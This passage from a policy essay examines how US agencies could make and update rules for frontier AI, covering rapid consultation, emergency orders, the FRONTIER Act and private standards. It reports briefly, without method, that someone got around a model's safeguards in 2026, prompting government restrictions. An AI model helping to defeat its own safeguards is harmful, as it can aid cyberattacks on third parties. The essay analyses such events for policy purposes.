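Language models make the problem worse because they can produce comments that look different from one another. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, showed this in 2019 by submitting 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, all written by a model far weaker than today's. They made up more than half of the comments, and people asked to pick them out did no better than chance.

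With almost no effort, a developer or an opponent of AI could now generate thousands of distinct technical objections to a hacking test, each with data and citations. Some would be good. The agency couldn't safely ignore any of them, since a court might later decide that one was significant. Answering them could take several times the 50 days in the calendar.

Agencies can use the same technology to group similar comments and extract their arguments. That would help, as long as a person checks the arguments the software ranks as minor. The government lost *Ohio v. EPA* over a concern that would have been easy to miss in a summary.

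Some agencies also want AI to write the rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that officials hoped to have a draft ready for OIRA within 30 days. If AI cut the calendar's drafting stage from 40 days to 10, the public could have its full 60 days to comment. But writing the text was never the slow part, and AI can't supply evidence that nobody has collected.

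A language model can supply plausible reasons for any decision, which is a problem for Mashaw's defence. If officials choose a pass mark and then have a model write the justification, the published reasons are not the ones they acted on. Caputo suggests that AI could research risk thresholds while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result. A further difficulty for an AI safety office is that the best drafting tools come from the companies it regulates.

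### Faster ways to consult

An agency can use an advance notice to ask for views before it writes a proposal. OIRA has only 10 working days to review an advance notice, so the Commerce Department could publish one soon after enactment and collect comments while staff drafted the proposal. The department could also ask about test design while the bill was still in Congress. Officials would hear people's views before becoming attached to a particular test, though the agency would still have to take comments on the proposal itself.

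Negotiated rulemaking brings the interested parties together to agree on a draft. It rarely saves time, although it sounds well suited to an industry with a handful of leading companies. The Congressional Research Service explains that the agency must still go through notice-and-comment afterwards, and that agencies now use the method less because it takes so much effort. For frontier AI, it would also let developers help write the first draft before most of the public had seen anything.

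An agency can issue or replace guidance much faster than a regulation, because guidance doesn't require notice-and-comment. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, thinks guidance and policy statements may be important for AI because the field changes quickly. For example, the Under Secretary could issue a regulation requiring developers to test their models' hacking ability with methods that still distinguish between current models. Guidance could then list suitable tests. When a new model beat one of them, officials could name a harder one that week.

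Companies may have no real choice about following agency guidance. Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people from agencies, industry and advocacy groups for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), and found that companies feel strong pressure to comply when they need an agency's approval to do business. Evaluators under the FRONTIER Act would be in that position. The U.S. House text lets the Under Secretary license an evaluator only if every element of its plan is adequate, and requires the license to be revoked if technology makes the evaluator's methods obsolete. Few applicants would reject a test that the guidance recommended. The largest developers, which must hire a licensed evaluator, would then face a test that nobody had commented on.

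A court might treat such guidance as a regulation in all but name. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), an appeals court threw out guidance on monitoring air pollution because the agency was in practice treating it as binding. The Under Secretary could reduce that risk by letting evaluators use any test at least as difficult as the recommended one, and by having each recommendation expire after, say, six months. The Food and Drug Administration already invites comments on drafts of its more important guidance. An AI office could invite comments for two weeks before each renewal, when it would also have results from the newest models.

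## When may a government act first and consult later?

Even a two-week comment period may be too long if an agency learns that a new model can take over hospital networks. US law lets agencies issue some binding rules first and ask for comments afterwards. In June 2026 the federal government went further and held back frontier models from two companies without making a rule.

### Legal grounds for skipping the proposal

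An agency normally has to publish a proposal before it issues a regulation. To leave that step out, it needs one of these grounds.

| Ground | When it applies | Would it cover an urgent hacking rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Good cause | Prior comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest | Possibly, with evidence of an urgent danger |
| Military or foreign affairs | The rule involves a military or foreign affairs function | Probably not, since the rule governs American companies' products |
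| Statutory exemption | Congress has excused a particular kind of rule | Only if Congress writes one |

The good-cause exception applies when comment is "impracticable" because of an emergency, "unnecessary" because the change is trivial, or "contrary to the public interest" because advance notice would itself cause harm. For example, if an agency proposed in January to block the release of certain models starting in March, a developer could release one in February.

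Courts read the military and foreign affairs exemption narrowly, because many immigration and trade rules affect other countries in some way. An AI agency could claim the exemption by arguing that foreign hackers use American models, but the same argument would exempt most software regulation.

Workplace safety law has an exemption from prior consultation that could serve as a model for AI. When workers face a grave danger from a new hazard, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency standard that binds employers as soon as it is published. OSHA then has six months to replace it with a permanent one.

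An agency with a valid ground for skipping prior consultation usually issues an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. For uncontroversial changes, it can use a direct final rule, which takes effect on a stated date unless somebody sends a serious objection. If somebody does, the agency withdraws the rule and starts again with a proposal. This works for correcting the name of a testing laboratory, but a developer could force the agency to withdraw a rule adding a new hacking test by sending one serious objection.

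Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could issue an interim final rule in an emergency, because the bill's regulations must follow the section of the Administrative Procedure Act that contains the good-cause exception. The bill's 180-day deadline probably wouldn't justify skipping consultation by itself, because courts have usually refused to treat a statutory deadline alone as good cause.

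### How courts test an emergency

In November 2021 the health secretary issued an interim final rule requiring hospitals and other facilities that take federal money to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19. The Supreme Court voted five to four in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) to let the rule take effect. The majority accepted that the rule needed to be in place before winter, when infections were likely to rise. It also excused the two months the department had spent writing the 73-page rule.

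The Federal Communications Commission lost a similar argument in *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014). Without first taking public comment, it had issued interim rules to limit the use of captioned telephone calls, which help people with hearing loss, because rising demand might exhaust the fund that paid for them. A federal appeals court struck the rules down. The court said that a financial emergency might justify skipping comment, but that the commission had offered little more than conjecture that one was coming.

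An AI agency would therefore need evidence of a particular danger, not just a general worry about fast progress. A court might accept evidence like AISI's finding that two models had beaten its hardest test network. But developers would reply that everyone knows hacking tests go out of date within months, so the agency should have had a replacement ready. An unexpected event, such as the attack on Hugging Face, would make a stronger case for acting first than the failure of another test.

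If a court finds that the agency had no good cause to skip consultation, it will normally set the rule aside, and the agency has to start again. If the mistake looks fixable and removing the rule would cause serious disruption, the court may leave the rule in force while the agency corrects the mistake. This matters for a rule that holds back a dangerous model, because the developer could release the model as soon as the rule was set aside.

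An agency can also fix a legally vulnerable interim rule by taking comments on it and then issuing a final rule. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld two final rules that began as interim rules, because the interim versions contained everything a proposal must contain. The Court declined to consider whether the agencies had kept an open mind about the comments. Late consultation can therefore help an agency defend a rule in court even if officials never intended to change it.

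### How often agencies do it

Agencies often issue rules without first publishing a proposal. GAO found in 2012 that they had done so for about 35% of the 568 major rules and 44% of the other rules issued between 2003 and 2010. Many of the non-major rules issued without a proposal were routine. Compliance Week reported that, in GAO's sample of rules without a proposal, agencies relied on good cause for 77% of the major rules and 61% of the rest.

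Agencies that invite comments after issuing a rule do not always respond to them. A Government Accountability Office (GAO) sample included 123 major rules issued without a prior proposal, and agencies invited comments on 77 of them. In 26 of those 77 cases, the agency neither answered the comments nor changed the rule, according to The Regulatory Review's *GAO Calls on Agencies to Respond to All Comments*. GAO called these cases a missed opportunity because agencies that did respond often improved their rules.

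One rule under the 2010 health care law drew more than 4,600 comments, but the government did not respond to them. Officials told GAO that 4,100 of the comments concerned a single aspect of the rule and that the comments had informed later guidance, according to The Hill's *Study*. Commenters had no way of knowing whether the comments had informed it.

The figures are old, and they include years when Congress set many tight deadlines for health and financial rules. They still suggest that about a third of the time, an agency that promises to consult later will not visibly do so. An interim final rule stays in force whether or not the agency completes the consultation, so busy officials move on to other work.

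### Why export controls move faster

The US government has used interim final rules on AI mainly to control exports. In January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule. It limited exports of advanced chips country by country and added the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models to the list of controlled technology. The department took comments after publication, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule.

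Two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it, saying that it had "stifled American innovation". An ordinary safety regulation would have been harder to drop, because repealing one normally takes another full rulemaking. The government made the diffusion rule quickly and dropped it almost as quickly, after companies had spent four months preparing for requirements they never had to meet.

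The department had used the same method in October 2022, when an interim final rule restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Some Chinese developers, no longer able to import the chips legally, rented time on chips in other countries.

Neither rule needed a finding of good cause, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the rulemaking requirements and court review provisions of the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act. Congress's reasons for the exemption apply well to chips. A company that reads a proposal to ban chip sales can stockpile chips before the ban starts, and officials may not want to publish what they know about a foreign army's purchases.

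These reasons apply less well to the hacking rule. Developers can't stockpile anything while an agency takes comments on a pass mark, and most of the evidence concerns American products rather than foreign military plans. An AI safety office also couldn't use the exemption, which covers only powers under the export law. Congress would have to write a new one and decide whether to remove court review as well as the comment period.

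### Eighteen days without two models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were capable enough at hacking to be covered. Under the order's terms, nothing in the section on the framework authorized mandatory licensing of new models.

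Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

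Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, said the letter had not explained the security concern in any detail. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the government had described the evidence only verbally. It said the method had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

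The government's account is more alarming. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, as saying that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the method could help make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when it refused.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department had already used such letters to block chip sales to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

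The law probably does not reach that far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet applied to foreign nationals from everywhere. People who use Fable also never receive its weights or code, and in 2016 the department said that "theoretical or potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government could argue that rivals can train their own models on Fable's replies, which makes access a slow way of copying the technology. The diffusion rule would have given the department clearer authority over the weights, but not over ordinary use of the model.

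Axios reported on 25 June, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, the government's first such request before a release. OpenAI agreed and started with a small group of partners whose names it gave to the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept good tools from the people who defend computer systems.

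Both restrictions ended quickly. Commerce first allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. OpenAI's wider release followed on 9 July, after more testing by CAISI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the release and a White House official who denied it, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official also said the June order bars mandatory licensing, but its text says only that one section of the order doesn't authorize licensing. This leaves other laws, including the one used against Anthropic, untouched.

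### What speed bought and what it cost

The letter to Anthropic took effect within hours, while a contested regulation takes roughly four years. It also got results. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also built a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests.

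It is less clear whether this made anyone safer. If Sacks was right, the letter may have kept a working weapon from foreign attackers. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, and the department published no technical assessment that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's claim.

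The lack of reasons made it hard to judge whether the government was being consistent. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, a rule based on that ability should have covered it too. Rozenshtein notes reports that officials had no plans to control comparable models, and that the defence secretary, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the letter. The order may have had nothing to do with that fight, and a written standard applied to every developer would have let the government show that.

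OpenAI's case raises a different problem. According to Sacks, Anthropic received an order after turning down a request. OpenAI got its own request 13 days after that order, so its lawyers had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused. Because the arrangement was called voluntary, OpenAI also had no decision to appeal.

The Anthropic order also received little review. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The export law's exemption left challengers with narrower arguments than usual, mainly that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or breached the constitution. One company sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

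On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent the Commerce Department a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked for the technical evidence. They also asked whether similar models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what would get the controls lifted, and whether Commerce had followed the public notice process that the export law requires for emerging technologies. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

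Critics who disagree about much else reached a similar conclusion. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for switching models off. The Cato Institute (2026), generally wary of regulation, said the episode strengthened the case for a federal framework. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process.

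### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The Act's emergency section would supply much of what the June letter lacked. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, starting with a provisional order. Before issuing one, the Secretary would have to warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger left no time to do so. The Secretary would also have to state in the order what creates the risk and what would end the restriction.

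Here is how the longest first round could run.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| 3 | Last day to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
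| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. The Secretary would also pick the hearing officer and make the decision, so the developer would be asking the department to overrule itself. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, which could take 45 days.

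The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Under the Act, they could have ended before a judge looked at the evidence, and possibly before the hearing. The Act's high threshold for catastrophic risk would have helped Anthropic most, since the Secretary would have had to find that such a risk was present or impending. A few minor, known flaws would not meet that standard, though a working cyber weapon might.

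The bill's protections have gaps. A final order needs a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one, so a department that publishes no methods can skip the assessment. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but need not publish provisional ones. Restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk must go through the emergency section, but restrictions on other grounds need not. The June letter cited military-intelligence uses, and a future Secretary could cite them too and argue that none of these safeguards apply.

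A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the department could order developers to slow or shut down models after a catastrophic incident. Waiting for an incident gives the government much stronger evidence, but it means the power can't be used to prevent the first one.

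### Expiry, answers and renewal

An expiry date is the most useful protection against urgent measures that outlast the emergency. With one, officials who do nothing lose the rule, whereas agencies kept the 26 rules GAO identified without answering the public's comments. But a rule may expire while the danger continues. OSHA issued an emergency standard in June 2021 to protect health workers from Covid-19, then withdrew most of it that December, when infections were rising sharply, because it couldn't finish the permanent version in time.

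The time limit therefore has to depend on how long the permanent rule takes to write. OSHA's ordinary standards take more than seven years on average, so six months was never realistic for a broad one. Replacing a single hacking test is much less work. The hypothetical calendar for the FRONTIER Act left 117 days between the proposal and the final rule, so an interim test could reasonably lapse after 180 days.

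Congress could make an interim rule expire unless the agency has published responses to comments received after the rule took effect and either confirmed or changed the rule. This would force the agency to publish its reasons, so that security researchers and judges could test them. It would not make officials open-minded, though, and developers would already have spent money complying by the time anyone read their objections.

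Limits on renewal are harder to get right. The FRONTIER Act bars a second provisional order on the same facts but lets the Secretary renew a final order any number of times, with a new finding every 90 days. Even one round, at 135 days, would take up more than three-quarters of the 174 days that OpenAI planned to keep GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. A few renewals could therefore end a model's commercial life even if no one had decided to ban it.

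A strict ban on renewal would be a mistake, though, because a model that could shut down hospitals on day 1 may still be able to on day 136. A better limit would let the Secretary issue the first final order alone but require a court's approval for each renewal, with the burden of proof on the government. If many models turned out to pose the same danger, the department should have to start an ordinary rulemaking instead of renewing orders against one company.

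None of this would apply to an informal request like the one to OpenAI, which has no legal force that could expire. Congress could require officials to publish any request to delay or limit a model, and the reason for it, within a few days. But the administration planned to share the details of the framework it completed in August only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials would not let those companies scan or photograph the document, so the companies have been working partly from memory. There is a good argument for classifying the hacking tests themselves, but it doesn't apply to the steps officials must follow before they hold a model back.

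## What happens when law adopts a privately written standard?

An emergency order restricts one dangerous model at a time, but a lasting rule on hacking needs a test that applies to every developer. A new government office may not have the staff to write a good test. It could instead adopt one from a private standards body and make it binding by citing it in a regulation.

American agencies routinely adopt privately written standards. In *Statement of Jim Pauley*, Pauley (2026) told Congress that federal regulations contain more than 23,000 references to privately developed standards. Pauley heads the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes the electrical code that most American electricians work from.

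### How a committee writes a standard

Many standards began as a response to accidents. Insurers and engineers founded the NFPA in 1896 after finding that installers all fitted fire sprinklers differently. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) traces its boiler code to a 1905 explosion that killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory.

The NFPA now has more than 250 technical committees, made up of volunteers from industry, government, universities and the public. A committee collects suggestions, debates them in open meetings and votes on a draft. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, requires them to consider all views, hear appeals and let outsiders take part. It also requires balance, meaning no single interest may dominate a committee. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity.

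Balance rules would stop AI developers from filling a hacking-test committee with their own staff, but would do less about unequal resources. The NFPA doesn't charge for committee seats or pay its volunteers, and its committees hold hundreds of multi-day meetings a year. A large developer can assign an engineer to a committee for two years, while a hospital with one security specialist probably can't spare that person for a week. The developers would then do much of the drafting, even with a minority of the votes.

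The need for agreement can also weaken a standard. Harter's *In Search of OSHA* quotes a 1970 Senate report that criticized many voluntary standards as "merely the lowest common denominator of acceptance by interested private groups".

The process is also slow for a field that changes as fast as AI. Pauley says an NFPA standard typically takes two or more years to write, and that committees revise each one every three to five years.

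### From private document to binding law

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be impractical or unlawful. Circular A-119, from the White House budget office, contains the instructions for doing so. Using existing standards saves agencies money and gives them expertise, and manufacturers don't have to meet one standard for the government and another for everybody else. Under the circular, agencies can reject a standard as impractical if it would be ineffectual or wouldn't suit the agency's mission. A hacking test that every new model had already beaten would surely count as impractical.

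Agencies adopt privately written standards through a legal method called incorporation by reference. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018), a properly incorporated document has the same force as if it were printed in the government's own regulations. The agency must summarise the document in its proposed rule, explain how people can get a copy, and take comments as usual. It then asks the Director of the Federal Register for approval at least 20 working days before submitting the final rule for publication. The Director checks that the agency has met the requirements but leaves the choice of standard to the agency.

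Two of those requirements work badly for a hacking test. Only published material qualifies, so an agency couldn't incorporate a secret test. A standards body could work around this by publishing the method (the number of attempts, the tools allowed, the scoring) and keeping the simulated networks secret. But the test's difficulty depends mostly on the networks, so the public would be commenting on a rule without seeing its most important part.

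The other requirement concerns who wrote the document. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) presumes that publications by the agency itself or by other federal agencies are unsuitable for incorporation. If CAISI, the federal office that tests frontier models, wrote the test, the Under Secretary would normally have to print it in full in the regulation. A privately written test would not have to be printed in full, but the rulemaking would be the same.

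### Why the law cites a fixed edition

Suppose the Under Secretary's regulation incorporates the 2028 edition of a privately written hacking test, which allows a model to break into at most 40 of 100 simulated networks. A year later, every new model breaks into all 100. The committee publishes a harder 2030 edition, but the regulation still requires the 2028 test because incorporation covers only the edition that the Director approved. To switch editions, the agency must amend the regulation, usually through another round of notice and comment.

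The agency's delay therefore adds to the committee's. If the committee took two years and the agency then took 117 days to go from proposal to final rule, as in the hypothetical calendar for the FRONTIER Act, the new test would arrive 847 days after work on it began. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would release about 45 flagship models in that time. The same problem occurs in industries that change much more slowly. A draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, describes agencies that began updating a rule, only for a still newer edition of the standard to appear before they finished (ACUS 2011). The legal objections below also come from that report.

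To keep up with revisions, a law can require "the latest edition" of a standard, which lawyers call dynamic incorporation. If the committee's next edition raised the limit from 40 break-ins to 60, federal law would become looser on the day the committee published it, although no official had decided that the country should accept more risk. The private nondelegation doctrine lets private bodies exercise government power only under an agency's authority and supervision, and the agency would not have supervised this change. With a fixed edition, an official has at least read the text and taken responsibility for it.

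Automatic adoption also denies the public a chance to comment on the new text and makes it harder for companies to know what the law requires on a given day. The draft report does not call all such arrangements unconstitutional, but the federal rules on incorporation forbid them.

Agencies have found ways to reduce the delay. ACUS recommends sending staff to committee meetings so that they can anticipate revisions. It also recommends using direct final rules for uncontroversial updates, though one serious objection would block such a rule. Some agencies also decline to penalise companies that follow a newer edition if it is at least as good as the old one.

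That last method could work well for the hacking test. Once models break into all 100 networks, developers can't pass the 2028 edition, so they would want to use the 2030 one. But the method would work badly for a test of safeguards. A developer can train its model to resist a published list of old tricks, and would then have a strong reason to stay with that list, since the method allows developers to use a newer edition but doesn't require it.

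ACUS also asked Congress for a faster procedure, under which anyone could petition an agency to adopt a revised standard, explaining the changes and their costs. The agency would publish the petition and take comments. If it found the update beneficial and consistent with the rule's purpose, it could issue a final rule without the other usual steps. This is the best of the available fixes, because an official still makes the decision and outsiders can still object. The FRONTIER Act has no such procedure. Congress could add one in a paragraph, though it would shorten only the agency's part of the wait.

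### What OSHA gained and lost by borrowing

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, adopted private standards on a huge scale in 1971. The 1970 law that created the agency required the labour secretary to adopt national consensus standards within two years, without ordinary rulemaking, except any that would not improve safety (OSHA, *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*). OSHA published its first set in May 1971, well before the deadline, and the rules took effect that August, according to the Department of Labor's *George Guenther Administration, 1971-1973*.

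Within six months of OSHA's creation, its rules filled a volume of the federal code, and hundreds more standards applied by reference. They included exposure limits for more than 400 toxic substances. OSHA could never have set so many standards at the pace of its own later rulemaking.

OSHA also copied a lot of nonsense. Harter, who had co-chaired a presidential task force on OSHA, describes editors changing "should" to "shall" and cutting the words that limited when a standard applied. One industry standard had warned workers who cut ice from ponds not to put it in their drinks, but OSHA's version banned all ice in drinking water. The ladder standard ran to 22 pages and gave the Latin names of acceptable woods. Time magazine found a rule requiring toilet seats with open fronts.

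The rules had large gaps. Safety engineers thought the detailed rules on machine guards covered at most 15% of the kinds of machine in general use.

In 1978 OSHA revoked 928 provisions as unnecessary or unrelated to safety. According to Marshall (1981), in *The Labor Department in The Carter Administration*, they made up roughly a tenth of the text of OSHA's standards. In 1984 the agency revoked another 153, most of which advised employers what they "should" do. Courts had refused to enforce such advice because the committees that wrote it had never agreed to make it compulsory.

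The advisory provisions had sometimes made it harder for OSHA to act against hazards. OSHA's *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) explains that employers also had a general duty to remove recognised hazards. But the commission that heard appeals had ruled that OSHA couldn't use that duty against a hazard covered by an advisory provision, even though the provision itself was unenforceable. An AI regulation that copied a sentence saying developers "should" test for hacking ability might cause the same problem, with a weak recommendation blocking the use of a broad duty that would otherwise have applied.

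Outdated standards proved harder to fix than trivial ones. The Senate knew in 1970 that many of the standards were seriously out of date and expected OSHA to revise them quickly. Several years later, Harter found that OSHA had not revised most of the standards, although ANSI had by then revised most of its own versions. The exposure limits were still in effect at OSHA's thirtieth anniversary.

About nine-tenths of the text survived the 1978 review, so the adoption was far from a complete failure, though some of the text may have survived only because replacing a standard was so slow. OSHA also lost political support because of its haste. Small businesses that had never followed these standards faced inspectors enforcing them, and in 1972 members of Congress introduced more than 80 bills to limit the agency's powers. OSHA could have spent its two years sorting useful provisions from silly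 ones. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline would leave much less time for that, though its office would also have far fewer standards to sort.

### Must the law be free to read?

Private standards are usually copyrighted, and their publishers sell them. In 2011 a toy safety standard cost $62 from the American publisher ASTM and about $241 from ISO, the international standards organisation. Agencies must make sure that incorporated standards are "reasonably available" to the people they affect, but the standards don't have to be free.

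Courts have been moving towards free access to standards incorporated into law. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a nonprofit could post such standards without permission. According to the Reporters Committee's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* page, the ruling protects non-commercial publication under fair use, which allows some unauthorised copying.

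In April 2026, a second appeals court went further in a case about UpCodes, a business that posts building codes free and sells tools for searching and annotating them. The Third Circuit refused ASTM's request to have ten of its standards taken down during the lawsuit, because UpCodes would probably win on fair use. ASTM had already updated nine of the ten, but UpCodes still showed the old editions because those were the ones in the law. The court doubted that free copies of old editions did much harm to sales of new ones. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) notes that the court lacked evidence on how much money ASTM stood to lose, so the ruling isn't final.

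Congress may settle the matter instead through the Pro Codes Act, which would let publishers keep copyright in incorporated standards if they post them free on a public website. Four senators, two from each party, reintroduced the bill in March 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards* (2026), and a House subcommittee held a hearing in April. Earlier versions failed in several Congresses, and this one will lapse too if it hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

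Opponents of the Pro Codes bill disagree with each other. The Association of Research Libraries' *Libraries Oppose the Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes (Pro Codes)* (2026) objects that the bill would interfere with libraries' ability to give the public access to the law. ASME objects that the bill would make standards bodies give away too much. *Written Testimony of John Delli Venneri* (2026) points out that a standards body can't stop a local official from citing its work. Under the bill, ASME would then have to publish the cited standard free, without compensation, or lose the copyright. Pauley supports the bill, partly because the NFPA already lets people read its incorporated standards online at no cost.

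The publishers are right that somebody has to pay for staff, meetings and editing. The NFPA takes no money from the industries its standards affect, and Pauley credits sales for its independence. But that model depends on many customers. Electricians across the country buy the electrical code, whereas a standard for testing frontier models would interest only a handful of developers, their evaluators and some researchers. Sales could hardly cover its cost, so the developers or the government would have to pay. Pauley calls industry funding "an obvious conflict of interest", and it clearly would be if developers paid for the standard used to test their own models.

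Copyright would therefore protect little revenue in frontier AI, while the case for free access is unusually strong. If a hacking test is too lenient, the people at risk include hospital patients with no connection to any AI company. A $241 fee is trivial for a developer but might deter a volunteer looking for flaws in the test. Public funding would replace the lost revenue, and the agency could make free publication a condition of the grant.

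### Softer links between law and standards

A statute can also refer to standards without making any of them compulsory. The table compares the main options for the hacking rule.

| Link | Effect on a developer | When a new edition appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed edition | Must pass the named test | Nothing changes until the agency amends its rule | Goes out of date |
| Latest edition | Must pass the newest test | The law changes at once | A private committee changes the law |
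| "Widely accepted" practices | Must explain how it uses them | Expectations shift gradually | Nobody knows exactly what it requires |
| Evidence of due care | Can cite compliance if someone sues | Depends on the wording | A weak standard can protect a careless company |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's framework must include information on how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches" to reducing risk. The text doesn't cite a particular edition of any standard, so it has no citation that can go out of date. A practice becomes enforceable once a developer writes it into its framework.

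It is hard to decide what counts as widely accepted. The frontier AI industry is so small that if the leading three or four companies used the same easy test, they could plausibly call it accepted practice. The Under Secretary could address this by naming particular standards in the minimum requirements for frameworks, but would then be citing fixed editions again.

Due-care provisions work through lawsuits. If a hospital sued a developer for negligence after an attack, the developer could point to its compliance with a recognised standard. Colorado's 2024 AI law, before the legislature rewrote it, went further by giving a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation themselves and also followed recognised risk-management standards, including the latest version of one from NIST, the federal standards agency. The European Union goes further still for certain official standards and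 presumes that a company following them has complied with the law.

Citing the latest version of a standard is less troubling in a law like Colorado's, because a company that dislikes the new text can defend itself in other ways. But the victim of an attack has no such choice. If the standard is too easy to meet and compliance is a full defence, a hospital that is attacked bears the loss instead of the developer. It would be safer to let courts treat compliance as evidence but still find that a careful developer would have done more, especially when everyone in the industry knew the test was obsolete.

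### No pass mark to adopt

The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks, and how the organisation audits itself and improves. Auditors can certify a company against it, but the certificate is little evidence of what any particular model can do. A certified developer could still release a model that breaks into computer networks.

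NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. Draft NIST guidance from 2024 and 2025 deals with the misuse of powerful models for cyberattacks and weapons, but it advises developers to define unacceptable risks and set thresholds themselves. NIST's CAISI has published test results for individual models, but these results don't define what score would be too dangerous.

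The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, has published papers on testing for dangerous capabilities and setting thresholds. The papers are useful for understanding how the companies think, but they did not go through a balanced committee, and they let each company set its own thresholds.

None of these documents sets a score above which a developer must withhold a model. The National Security Agency's classified tests come closest, but they only determine which models the voluntary federal framework covers, and a law can't incorporate them because they are secret.

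CAISI is the body most likely to write something better. In June the House science committee voted unanimously to write the office into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. If CAISI took a draft hacking test to a private committee in January 2027 and the committee worked at the NFPA's usual pace, the first edition would appear in 2029 at the earliest.

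## Can an industry-funded body write and enforce binding rules?

A standards committee can write a hacking test, but it can't make developers use it. Several proposals from 2026 would have a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) both write and enforce the rules. An SRO is a private body funded by the industry it regulates and supervised by an agency. Congress already relies on SROs in stockbroking, futures trading, electricity and horse racing.

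### How FINRA regulates brokers

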